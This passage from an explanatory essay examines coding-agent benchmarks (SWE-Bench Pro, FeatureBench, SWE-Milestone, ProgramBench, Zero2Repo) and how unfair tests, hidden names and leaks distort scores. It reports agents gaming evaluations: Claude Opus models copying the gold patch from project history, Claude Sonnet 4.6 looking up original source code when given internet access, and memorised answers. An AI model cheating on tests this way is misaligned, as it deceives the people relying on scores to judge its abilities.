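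Because SWE-Bench Pro gives agents the interface, it doesn't test how well they would design one. Somebody adding Google Books to a real project has to decide whether fetching and converting a record should be separate functions, what to return when a lookup fails, and whether the new code belongs in the Amazon file. In SWE-Bench Pro, those decisions are already in the specification, so an agent with poor design judgement can get the same score as one with excellent judgement, provided both can write the listed functions.

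The listed file paths also make the task easier by showing the agent where to make its change, which is hard to find in a large project.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well agents implement a change after receiving "significant details", not how well they resolve ambiguity. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve a software specification, notes that earlier benchmarks for coding agents normally supply the design and treat it as given.

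Real users don't usually supply these names. Kim and colleagues examined 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents, and 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that bare. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* makes a similar point with the Google Books task. The SWE-Bench Pro version is 6,008 characters long and contains about 39 names from the code, while Snorkel AI's version of the same request is 639 characters long and contains none.

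The short version is more realistic, but the project's tests can't grade it fairly. To do so, Snorkel AI needs an agent that writes tests to fit each submitted solution. Deng and colleagues instead restricted the solution so that ordinary tests would work, and they list this dependence on the tests among their benchmark's limitations. Their choice is defensible if people read the scores as a measure of how well an agent implements a feature, but the scores are a poor basis for deciding whether it can be left to plan one.

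### Correct patches still failed

The extra fields should at least have made the grading fair. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, a startup that was releasing a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. By its judgement, the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. (Datacurve's own summary rounds these differently, to 25% and 8%.)

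VentureBeat also describes the result as a 32% error rate, which seems to come from adding 24% and 8.5%. Adding them is valid only if both are shares of all attempts. If 24% is a share of the correct patches and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the overall error rate must be between the two. Either way, the verdicts came from a language model, the sample was small, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome.

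One of its cases is easy to check by reasoning, however. The gold patch had reorganised a private helper function. An agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it, and failed because the tests imported a name that existed only in the original developer's solution. This is the same problem as in the Pylint case. SWE-Bench Pro was designed to avoid it, but the interface field covers *public* classes and functions, so it can omit a private helper that the tests import.

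*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large automatically built collection of tasks, uses a language model to extract interface entries from the gold patch for whatever the tests call. This could close the gap, since in principle the entries include private helpers. But it also reveals more of the design, including parts that the original developer never meant other code to use.

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the specifications, the tests and models' attempts. For the flagged tasks, agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex inspected the projects and ran tests, and a researcher then made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming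 a view before consulting the filter's analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated about 30%. These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from OpenAI's February audit. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

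OpenAI sorted the problems into four main categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (called "narrow" in February) | The tests insist on details of the code that the specification leaves open | Too low |
| Underspecified prompts (called "wide" in February) | The tests check requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
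| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested feature | Too high |
| Misleading prompts | The specification points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The audit's main example also comes from Open Library. The agent has to write a method, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that turns an entry in a table of contents into a line of text. The specification describes the format down to the individual spaces, and its example starts with one space:

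`[space]| Chapter 1 | 1`

The test requires two:

`[space][space]| Chapter 1 | 1`

An agent that follows the example exactly will fail. OpenAI writes out the word "space" to make the difference visible, and a person preparing the task could easily have missed it.

This mistake is worse than an omission. If the specification had not mentioned spacing, an agent might have looked at how the project formats similar text and had some chance of passing. Because the specification gives a wrong example, an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions. Longer specifications leave fewer details to guess, but each added detail has to be right.

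OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### How a model scored 80.3%

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3% on the same public set, which Morph, a software vendor, lists as the result of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That score corresponds to 587 of the 731 tasks, so the model must have passed a good number of the broken ones. Some arithmetic shows how many, even if it solved every other task:

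| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests as the main problem | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since they make a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that OpenAI considered broken for other reasons.

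An agent can therefore still pass a "broken" task, because it may guess or infer the detail that a test requires, as on SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve's figures fit this, since tests that rejected 24% of correct patches would have accepted the other 76%.

Some models may also have memorised the answers. Scale AI chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay open, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on them, but this doesn't seem to have worked. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points to footnotes in the companies' announcements. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation next to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic reported in its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its search for memorised tasks had also flagged some in SWE-Bench Pro.

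According to VentureBeat, agents could also look up the answer during the test, because the files they received included the project's full history, with the gold patch in it. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the solution this way in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures don't show how Claude Fable 5 got its score, because they are for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that concern about copying led Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

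A model that has memorized or copied Open Library's finished code may put two spaces before the chapter title despite the instructions, and the grading script will count that as a success.

The rise to 80.3% also looks steeper than it should. OpenAI's starting point, eight months earlier, is 23.3%, which is also what Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium effort with the $2 limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in their main results, which they list separately from the cost-limited runs. If 23.3% comes from the limited run, some of the apparent progress comes from a larger budget.

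### Repairing the tasks

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore had to find the broken tasks themselves before they could recalculate the scores without them.

Zheng, Shang and colleagues did this in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, released in September 2026. Aggarwal and Hu describe how they collected 119 public tasks that people had reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. In 75 cases the reason was an overly narrow test, which required a particular string, type, order or boundary-case behavior that the specification didn't mention.

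Names and file paths aren't on that list of faults. The interface field seems to have dealt with many of those problems, leaving cases where a test can find and run the code but accepts only one of several reasonable results. Reports from users may be a skewed sample, and Datacurve's private helper shows that some names are still missing. Even so, exact results are harder to specify than names, because a test can check a function's output for any number of inputs, and the specification's writer has to notice every case in which developers might reasonably differ.

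The repairs cover only part of the problem. Even if OpenAI had judged all 102 revised tasks broken, they would make up about half of the 200 broken tasks found by the agent review and 41% of the 249 found by the engineers. Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges flagged 35% of the original public tasks as overspecified. When checking the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu chose not to use the revised tasks as examples of fair ones, because a task with one repaired test may still contain another that is too strict.

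## New features: FeatureBench and SWE-Milestone

SWE-Bench Pro's hand-written interface lists sometimes omit a name that the tests use. A script can copy the names from the gold patch instead, but somebody still has to decide which ones to reveal. Agents have to guess if the list has too few names, but they receive much of the original developer's design if it has too many.

Two benchmarks from 2025 handle this differently. FEA-Bench lists every function and class that the gold patch adds, with its file and signature. NoCode-bench, whose tasks start from a change to a project's documentation, reveals less. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), which apparently calls it Doc2Feat-bench, explains that it gives only names that appear in both the gold patch and the new tests, without signatures. Some of these names are irrelevant, such as the name of a module that both import.

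*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* therefore proposes a stricter rule, under which the agent learns a new name only if the gold patch defines it and the tests use it, or the other way round. The researchers applied four rules to the same 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks:

| Names the agent receives | Average per task |
|---|---|
| New names defined in the gold patch and used in the tests, or the reverse | 1.2 |
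| Names in both the gold patch and the tests, as in NoCode-bench | 4.8 |
| Every new definition, as in FEA-Bench | 7.7 |
| An automatic imitation of SWE-Bench Pro's own fields | 17.2 |

For each name, the agent also got the file and, for functions, the signature. An agent running GPT 5.6 Luna resolved 91 tasks with the shortest lists and between 92 and 95 with the longer ones. It had one attempt per task, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra names apparently did little to help it pass.

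A hint can also give away too much about a single name. One task in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, is to add a function that picks a suitable language setting. The short hint gives the name `get_best_parsable_locale`, its file and its two parameters. The full hint is thirteen times as long and includes the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the exception to raise. Much of that is the solution, but an agent with the short hint has to guess the exception if a test checks for it.

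### FeatureBench: cutting a feature out

*FeatureBench*, released in February 2026, has 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. Its developers didn't look for pull requests that added a feature, because a feature often grows over several of them and it is hard to work out afterwards which ones belong together. They took finished projects and cut features out. The procedure is almost entirely automatic:

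1. A script finds a test file that passes on the finished project. This file supplies the fail-to-pass tests, and up to five others supply the pass-to-pass tests.
2. The script runs all these tests with Python's tracing tool, which records every function call, and builds a graph of which functions depend on which.
3. A language model reads the fail-to-pass file and separates the imported functions that it tests from those that merely help with testing.
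4. Starting from the tested functions, the script follows the graph. It keeps any function that the pass-to-pass tests also use and removes the others, up to a limit of 3,000 to 5,000 lines.
5. The script checks that the pass-to-pass tests still pass, that the fail-to-pass tests now fail, and that everything passes again once the code is back.
6. It writes the specification, taking signatures and import paths from the removed code and descriptions from the docstrings, the explanatory notes that programmers attach to functions. A language model writes any docstring that is missing.

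The removed code is the gold patch. The agent has to rebuild it under its old name and at its old location so that the tests can call it.

The third step is the least certain. Experts went through 605 import statements and found 158 tested objects. The language model had found 141 of these and wrongly added 33 others. Such mistakes probably make a task larger or smaller, but they shouldn't force the agent to guess, because the interface also includes any helper that the script removes by mistake.

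This avoids the main weakness of SWE-Bench Pro's interface lists, which cover only public functions. The list in *FeatureBench* starts from whatever the test file imports, so it should include a private helper if a test needs one. *FeatureBench* overstates the benefit when it says that its method guarantees that a correct implementation will pass. The tests also compare values, and the specification may omit some of the behaviour they check, because programmers write docstrings for readers who can see the code, which the agent can't.

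To check for such omissions, the developers had a senior engineer revise the specifications of 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex then solved six of them instead of five, while Gemini 3 Pro still solved three. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few solved tasks the check could have missed a lot.

The tasks come in two levels. At level 1, the agent adds the missing feature to the existing project, and the surrounding code gives it some idea of how the feature should fit in. At level 2, it gets no code and has to write the feature from scratch. One task from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, exists at both levels.

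| Model and agent software | All tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average share of fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 32.4% |

The percentages imply 166 tasks at level 1 and only 34 at level 2, so each level 2 score represents two or three solved tasks. These models came out in late 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do a year later.

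The numbers in the last column are much higher than those in the first. A level 1 task has 63 fail-to-pass tests on average, compared with nine in SWE-bench, and the agent has to pass them all, so an occasional unfair test does far more damage. Suppose one test in 200 requires a detail nobody could guess. A task with nine tests has about a 4% chance of containing such a test, and a task with 63 has a 27% chance. On the tasks from `packaging`, a library for handling Python version numbers, GPT-5.1-Codex passed an average of 93.5% of the fail-to-pass tests but solved no task. Either ordinary bugs or a few overspecified tests could explain that.

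There is some evidence that the agents themselves caused most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5's most common error was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. A test that imports a missing function raises an `ImportError` instead, so a `NameError` more likely means that the agent forgot an import or a definition in its own code. *FeatureBench* attributes these errors to agents losing track of references between files, and many type and attribute errors to agents guessing how existing code worked without opening the file.

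Two further experiments used the 30-task subset. In the first, the developers deleted the signatures and import paths from the specifications. Gemini 3 Pro then solved one task instead of three, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved five instead of six. *FeatureBench* calls this a marked decline, but a combined drop of three tasks is weak evidence for how much names matter.

In the second experiment, the agents kept the interface and could also see the tests. Gemini solved 18 tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19. The agents already had the names, so the tests must have helped in other ways. An agent can read the exact results required, run the tests, fix what fails and try again. It can also write code that works only on the tested inputs. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but it suggests that agents with a full interface still lacked much of what they needed to pass.

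### SWE-Milestone: building on earlier work

Cutting code out of a finished project produces exact interfaces, but developers don't normally build software that way. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) instead follows a project's real history, divided into milestones. Each milestone is a group of related commits that together achieve a development goal, and is smaller than a release. The agent works through a series of milestones, building on the code it wrote for earlier ones.

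Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that the benchmark has 98 graded milestones from seven projects. The average milestone has about 1,350 words of specification and 490 lines of changes.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, October 2026) audits these milestones for what Ding calls a specification-oracle gap. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct, here the tests. A gap exists where passing the tests requires information that the specification never states, such as the name of a constant, the path of a module or the exact text of a message. Where there is a gap, the benchmark partly measures whether an agent reproduces details of the original project.

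This is close to Aggarwal and Hu's definition of an overspecified test, but they asked language models to judge each task, while Ding built a static audit, a program that examines code without running it. The audit works for five programming languages and classifies each name, path and literal value that every graded test depends on. On examples held back from its development, it had a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 92.9%, so about one in nine of its findings was a false alarm and it missed about one in 14 real cases.

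The audit found that 25 of the 98 milestones contain a test that depends on a name or path that the specification doesn't state and the agent couldn't infer. A few of the 25 may be false alarms, but the count doesn't cover tests that depend on exact messages or other values, which caused most of the known faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

To see whether these gaps affect scores, Ding compared build units, the parts of a project that a compiler builds together, across 35 published runs of the benchmark. Units with a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable units without one. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the hidden details eliminated more than 60% of the passes agents would have had. But units that introduce many new names may also be harder in other ways, and matching units can't completely rule that out.

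A second experiment removes this doubt. Ding took the reference solution, which passes all the tests, and withheld one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for the affected unit no longer compiled. The rest of the solution was still correct, so poor code can't have caused the failures.

Units with hidden names still passed in 19.4% of the published runs. A missing name almost always stops compilation, so agents in the passing runs must nearly always have produced the right name, by a lucky guess or by remembering the project.

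### Why one missing name is so costly in a compiled language

In Python, a missing import stops the test file that contains it, as in the Pylint task, but other test files still run. If a test reaches the missing function in some other way, perhaps only that test fails, because Python looks up most names when it runs the line that uses them.

A compiler checks every name before the program starts. Suppose a Go package has 40 tests and one of them calls `ParseRange`, but the agent named that function `ReadRange`. The compiler stops with `undefined: ParseRange`. Because Go compiles all of a package's tests into one program, all 40 fail, including those for code the agent never touched. Java projects usually compile a module's tests together too, with the same result.

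Tests in these languages may also depend on more new names. In the sample that *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* used, 66 of 131 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro had tests that relied on a new name, with an average of 2.4 names in each. Of 40 Java tasks from another benchmark, 29 had such tests, with an average of 6.7 names. The comparison is rough because the projects differ in more than their language. An agent is less likely to guess every name when the tests use more of them.

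How much a compilation error lowers an agent's score depends on the benchmark's scoring rule. If a task requires every test to pass, failing one test has the same effect as failing all 40. If an agent earns partial credit for each test, a compilation error reduces what would have been 39 out of 40 to zero.

Compilation also makes unfair tests harder to remove. In Python, graders can often ignore one bad test's result and count the others, but in Go, a test that doesn't compile keeps every test in its package from running. Someone has to delete the bad test from the source code, discard all the package's tests, or tell the agent the name the test expects. Ding released both corrected lists of tests to exclude and additions to the specifications. For compiled projects, the additions preserve more of the testing.

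In a chain of tasks, one mismatched name can cause repeated failures. Suppose the tests for the first milestone call `ParseRange`, but the agent writes `ReadRange` and nobody tells it that the tests failed. If the tests for the third milestone also call `ParseRange`, they won't compile either, even if all the agent's later work is correct. A later specification may also require the agent to extend `ParseRange`, which doesn't exist in its version of the project. Ding's formal definition of the gap includes inconsistencies that arise from such chains.

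### The ranking hardly changed

These gaps apparently did not change the leaderboard, since the ranking of agents was robust when Ding removed the affected tests. This is plausible if the hidden names hurt all agents about equally, because every score would then be too low but the order would stay the same. SWE-Milestone is therefore more reliable for comparing agents than one would expect from the 25 affected milestones.

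The scores are less reliable than the ranking. The affected tests shifted results within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduce the original names. With seven projects, a reader interested in one kind of software may be relying on a single project's score. Readers also need accurate scores, not just a stable ranking, to judge how much of a feature agents can build without help.

### How the specification was written

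Ding applied the audit to four more benchmarks and found very different rates of unstated details, which seemed to depend on where the specifications came from. A third or more of the tasks were affected in benchmarks that used release notes or summaries by a language model, compared with almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

Release notes do badly because they tell users what is new, as in "Filters now accept date ranges", and users don't need to know that a function called `ParseRange` handles them. A language model that summarises a change leaves out such names for much the same reason. Screening gives someone a chance to notice the missing names but doesn't guarantee that they will, since three reviewers passed the Pylint task.

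Cuadron and Gupta were unusually thorough in matching specifications to tests. Their benchmark has 5,600 requests in 280 chains of 20. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each specification from the new tests, drawing also on commit messages and issues. Two models then tried to solve each request without seeing the tests, and between them solved 78%. The researchers checked the remaining requests for behaviour that the tests require but the specification omits, and either rewrote them or kept them as hard but fair. Finally, models from three families compared every specification with its tests, and the specification was revised until all three accepted it.

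The results suggest that this worked. Ten agents, given one request at a time, completed an average of 95% of the requests. Unstated details can therefore have caused failures on at most 5% of requests on average, though agents may have guessed some of those details correctly. The specifications aren't especially long, at about 600 words per request.

But if the original developers forgot to test part of a feature, a specification written from the tests may omit that part too, and an agent that leaves it out will pass. The specification then matches the tests because it describes a smaller task.

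## Whole programs tested from the command line: ProgramBench

When an agent writes an entire program, there is no existing code for a test to call. Benchmark builders have often dealt with this by keeping a skeleton of the original project. Commit0, for example, removes the function bodies from 54 Python libraries but keeps the function names and parameters, so the old unit tests still work. The agent writes only the function bodies and doesn't decide how the program is organised.

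The alternative is black-box testing, which uses the finished program only from outside, as its users would, by giving it an input and checking the output. This is easiest with command-line programs, which people run by typing a command, because their input and output are mostly text and files. Testing a web application requires a browser. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which Meta released on 6 May 2026, applies black-box testing to 200 programs.

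### A program the agent can run but not read

The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation. It has to write source code and a build script that produce a program with the same behavior. It can use any programming language and file structure. The originals are open-source projects ranging from small tools, such as the file finder `fzf`, to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code.

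The file permissions let the agent run the program but not read it, so it can't use a decompiler to turn the program back into code. It also can't submit a copy of the original, because the graders first delete every file identical to it. The agent has no internet access either. When Yang and colleagues allowed access in a trial, a majority of nine language-model judges found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts. In most of those, the model had looked up the original source code.

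The agent therefore has to learn the details by running the original program, although the documentation lists the commands, at least in principle. To find out what should happen when an input file is missing, for example, it can run the original with the name of a nonexistent file and copy the error message. In the earlier benchmarks, an agent that was unsure about a return value had no way to check it.

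### How the tests are made

Many of the original projects have unit tests, but few have thorough tests of the whole program. Yang and colleagues therefore had a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones. Unlike the agents being graded, it could read the source code. The procedure has five steps:

1. The test-writing agent tries out the program and writes tests that run it and check the printed text, the files it creates or its exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It also reuses suitable tests from the project, which make up about a fifth of the total.
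2. It measures which lines of the source code the tests cause to run, and writes more tests to reach the others.
3. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, flags weak tests. Examples are tests that check only the exit code or look for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters. The agent has to revise them.
4. A script runs each test several times on the original program and discards any that doesn't pass every time.
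5. The script also runs the tests on a dummy, a trivially wrong program, and discards any that pass.

The original program corresponds to the gold patch in SWE-bench, and the dummy corresponds to the old code. One of the resulting tests, for the compression tool zstd, compresses random data and checks that the command `zstd --test` accepts the compressed file. It then changes one byte of the file and checks that the command rejects it. Any correct replacement for zstd passes this test, however its code is written.

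The result is 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The linter reduced the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the script then discarded the tests that the dummy still passed.

The check against the original matters because the test writer is often wrong about what a program does. A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post from May 2026, found that the original program failed 79 tests in one task, about 10% of the total. Those tests were marked as ignored, so they shouldn't affect scores.

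The dummy is a much weaker check because it exposes tests that almost any program would pass, but not those that a plausible but faulty program would pass. Measuring which lines run doesn't expose the second kind either, since a test can run a line without checking its result. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) gives the example of cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters. Most of its tests check the command-line options, and the few for the animation only check that something happened, so a program with a poor animation could get a very high score.

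### A unit test rewritten as a command

The CSV export task from the first section shows what changes when a black-box test replaces a unit test. One of its tests called a private helper:

`assert _escape_cell('a"b') == '"a""b"'`

In a CSV file, a cell that contains a quotation mark has to be enclosed in quotation marks, with the original mark doubled. The test checks this, but only in programs that have a function called `_escape_cell`. To rewrite it, the tester needs an input to the whole program whose output depends on the same behaviour:

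```python
def test_export_doubles_quotes(exe, tmp_path):
    report = tmp_path / "report.txt"
    report.write_text('a"b\n')
    result = run([exe, "export", report, "--format", "csv"])
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert result.stdout == b'"a""b"\n'
```

The test writes a one-cell report to a file, runs the program (`exe`) on it, and compares the printed output byte for byte. The two tests give different verdicts on programs that all produce valid CSV:

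| Program | Unit test | Command-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes cells in a function called `quote_cell` | Fails | Passes |
| Is written in Go | Fails | Passes |
| Has a correct `_escape_cell`, but ends each line with `\r\n` | Passes | Fails |

The last program fails because it ends lines with `\r\n` and the test accepts only `\n`, although both are common line endings. Python's CSV module writes `\r\n` by default, so an agent could easily make this choice without noticing.

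The new test also depends on names, because it needs a command called `export` and an option called `--format`. Every test needs some way to run the code, but users have to know the names in a command-line test anyway, and in ProgramBench the agent can look them up in the documentation and try them on the original program.

### One solved task in the first week

Yang and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the new program passes every test. They also report how many tasks are "almost" resolved, with at least 95% of the tests passed. None of the nine models they tested for the launch resolved a task. Five days later, the benchmark's website, ProgramBench (2026), listed the first success:

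| Model | Date | Resolved | At least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 May 2026 | 0 of 200 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 May 2026 | 0 of 200 | 6 |
| GPT 5.5, high reasoning effort | 11 May 2026 | 1 of 200 | 10 |
| GPT 5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 11 May 2026 | 1 of 200 | 27 |

Lieret (2026) reports in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that one of the two GPT 5.5 runs solved the task in C and the other in Python. No unit test from the original project could have graded both solutions.

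The figures are from May 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Most of the failures at the time were probably real. Claude Opus 4.6 passed an average of 52% of a task's tests, and a few unfair tests can't explain why it failed the other 48%. The cause is less clear for the 26 tasks on which GPT 5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests but not all of them. It failed each of those tasks because of a handful of tests, which could have exposed real bugs or required something unreasonable.

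The website advises against using the average pass rate as the main score, because every task includes very easy tests, such as checking the program's help text. A 95% threshold is also flawed, because some tasks have almost 15,000 tests and a program could fail hundreds of them and still count as almost resolved.

### Exact output and undocumented commands

Tests that require an exact result caused most of the known faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and ProgramBench's tests can be just as exact. The linter flags any test that accepts either of two outputs, with an instruction to choose the one the original program produces. Yang and colleagues argue that this is fair because the agent can run the same command and see the answer. They considered separating meaningful behaviour from accidents of the original code, but found the distinction too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place may be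 irrelevant in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path.

This is a good answer to the objection that agents have to guess, but not every detail is worth reproducing. If the original prints `a.txt: not found` and the new program prints `cannot find a.txt`, most people won't care, but the task counts as failed. Exactness matters more when other software reads the output, which is common with command-line tools.

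The argument also assumes that an agent can find out which commands to try. Yang and colleagues call a test overspecified only if it checks something that the instructions don't state and that the agent can't possibly discover. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. But *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests for seqtk, a toolkit for biological sequences, use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. An agent could discover one of them, `kfreq`, by typing its name, but it has no reason to try that. By Aggarwal and Hu's definition these tests are overspecified, since competent developers would almost certainly miss `kfreq`.

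The way the tests are made probably encourages this kind of mistake. The test writer can see the source code and keeps looking for lines its tests haven't reached, so it will find the code behind undocumented commands.

The median task has 770 tests, so even rare mistakes of this kind would affect many tasks. If one test in 1,000 had such a mistake, and these tests were spread at random, about 54% of tasks with 770 tests would contain at least one. The true rate is unknown, and seqtk is only one example.

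An agent might still pass if its model has memorised the original source code. ProgramBench's website plays down memorisation, partly because scores didn't change drastically when agents had to use a different language from the original. Changing the language makes memorised code harder to copy, but a model that has memorised `kfreq` can implement it just as well in Python as in C.

### ProgramBench Vetted

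Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks of the same kind, built to correct faults Vetto found when auditing the original. Vetto publishes both the tasks and the account of their advantages, and has an interest in presenting its method as better.

One fault is duplicated tests. If ten tests check the same option, a program that gets it right earns ten times the credit. This distorts the average pass rate and can push a program over the 95% threshold, but it hardly affects which tasks are resolved, because failing even one test fails the task. Vetto also aims to stop programs from earning most of their score with a shallow imitation of the interface, which is the problem with cmatrix.

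The other faults concern fairness, the quality of the agent's working environment, and ways to cheat, such as traces of the original code left in the agent's files. Vetto generates tests for each program in up to 15 separate runs, using five different models, and then removes the duplicates. Other agents look for leaks and try to exploit the tests, and people make the final decisions. The tests still have to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

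Vetto keeps the original's central idea, that the agent learns most of the specification by running a program. This limits both benchmarks to software that already exists, because someone who asks for a new program has no finished copy for the agent to run.

### Two benchmarks without a program to copy

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also take their tasks from existing projects, but the agents never see the original program, so they must be told in some other way how the tests will run their code.

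| | ProgramBench | ICAE-Bench | Zero2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of paper | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tasks | 200 | 480 | 17 |
| What the agent receives | A program to run, with documentation | A short, vague request, and answers to up to 16 questions | Detailed requirements and a list of public names |
| How the tests reach the code | Commands | Input and output cases, through an adapter | The listed functions and commands |
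| Best result reported | 1 task resolved (GPT 5.5) | 38.2% of cases passed (Claude Opus 4.8) | 15 tasks solved (GPT-6 Astra) |

The results aren't comparable, since the tasks, the models and the scoring all differ.

Peng and colleagues start from a project's existing tests and keep only what someone could observe from outside. They turn each test into a case in JSON, a text format for data that most languages can read. The CSV test might become:

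`{"input": {"action": "export", "format": "csv", "cells": [["a\"b"]]}, "expected": "\"a\"\"b\"\n"}`

The agent has to write an adapter, a small program that reads the input, calls the right part of the agent's code and returns the output. The code can then have any names and structure. This allows black-box tests of projects that were never command-line programs. Because error names differ between languages, Peng and colleagues also replace them with general categories, so a Go program doesn't have to produce a Python `ValueError`.

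The adapter creates a new way to fail. MiniMax-M2.5 didn't supply the required test script for 189 of the 480 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 left it out for 29. Some of those projects may have contained working code that the tests couldn't reach, as happens in SWE-bench when a function has the wrong name. The failure is fairer here because the agents had clear instructions, but a missing script is still weak evidence about the rest of the program.

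To find errors in the test cases, Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 build each project from the full requirements and then inspected the failures. They corrected any test cases that were wrong and any requirements that were incomplete. This goes further than running the tests on the original program, which can't reveal missing requirements.

Zero2Repo has an interface list like SWE-Bench Pro's. The list specifies the names, arguments, return types and error types that the hidden tests use, and the agent designs the rest. Yang, Shi and colleagues rewrote the original projects' tests so that they no longer call private helpers, which SWE-Bench Pro's lists sometimes left out.

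A list of names is hard to avoid when the product is a library, a collection of functions for other programmers to call. One Zero2Repo task is to write a library that reads settings files in the TOML format. Programmers call `tomlparse.loads` and can use its `parse_float` parameter to pass their own function for converting decimal numbers. The test passes Python's `Decimal` and checks that `0.1` comes back as exactly `Decimal("0.1")`, without the tiny rounding error of ordinary decimals in Python. A JSON test case cannot contain a Python function. An adapter could offer `Decimal` as a named option, but then the test would no longer check that programmers can pass any function they like. Because `parse_float` is part of the requested library, a test that requires the name is fair as long as the agent knows it.

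Yang, Shi and colleagues also run Zero2Repo's tests on versions of the program with deliberate defects or forbidden shortcuts, which are harder to catch than a dummy. Each of these versions has to fail. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode solved 14.

Of the 121 rejected submissions, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. On a task to read and write YAML, another settings format, three of the 18 combinations of model and agent software passed exactly 505 of 507 tests. Three others passed all 507, which makes it less likely that the matching scores came from two tests requiring something unusual. Yang, Shi and colleagues haven't yet traced failed tests to their causes, so it isn't clear how many of the near misses were real bugs.

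### What happens inside the program

Black-box tests check only a program's behaviour, so they accept any internal structure and can't reward a good one. Yang and colleagues say ProgramBench tests software design because it leaves every design decision to the agent. But its tests measure design only indirectly, if a badly organised program becomes too confusing for the agent to finish.

The agents' programs looked different from the originals. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had three code files and 1,173 lines of code, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the original. Many had nearly all their code in one or a few files, with fewer and longer functions. Some of the missing code may belong to features that the agents never built, and a short program isn't necessarily a bad one. Putting everything in a single file might make a program harder to change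 later, but it wouldn't affect the score. A program that ran a hundred times slower than the original would also get the same score, provided it finished before the tests timed out.

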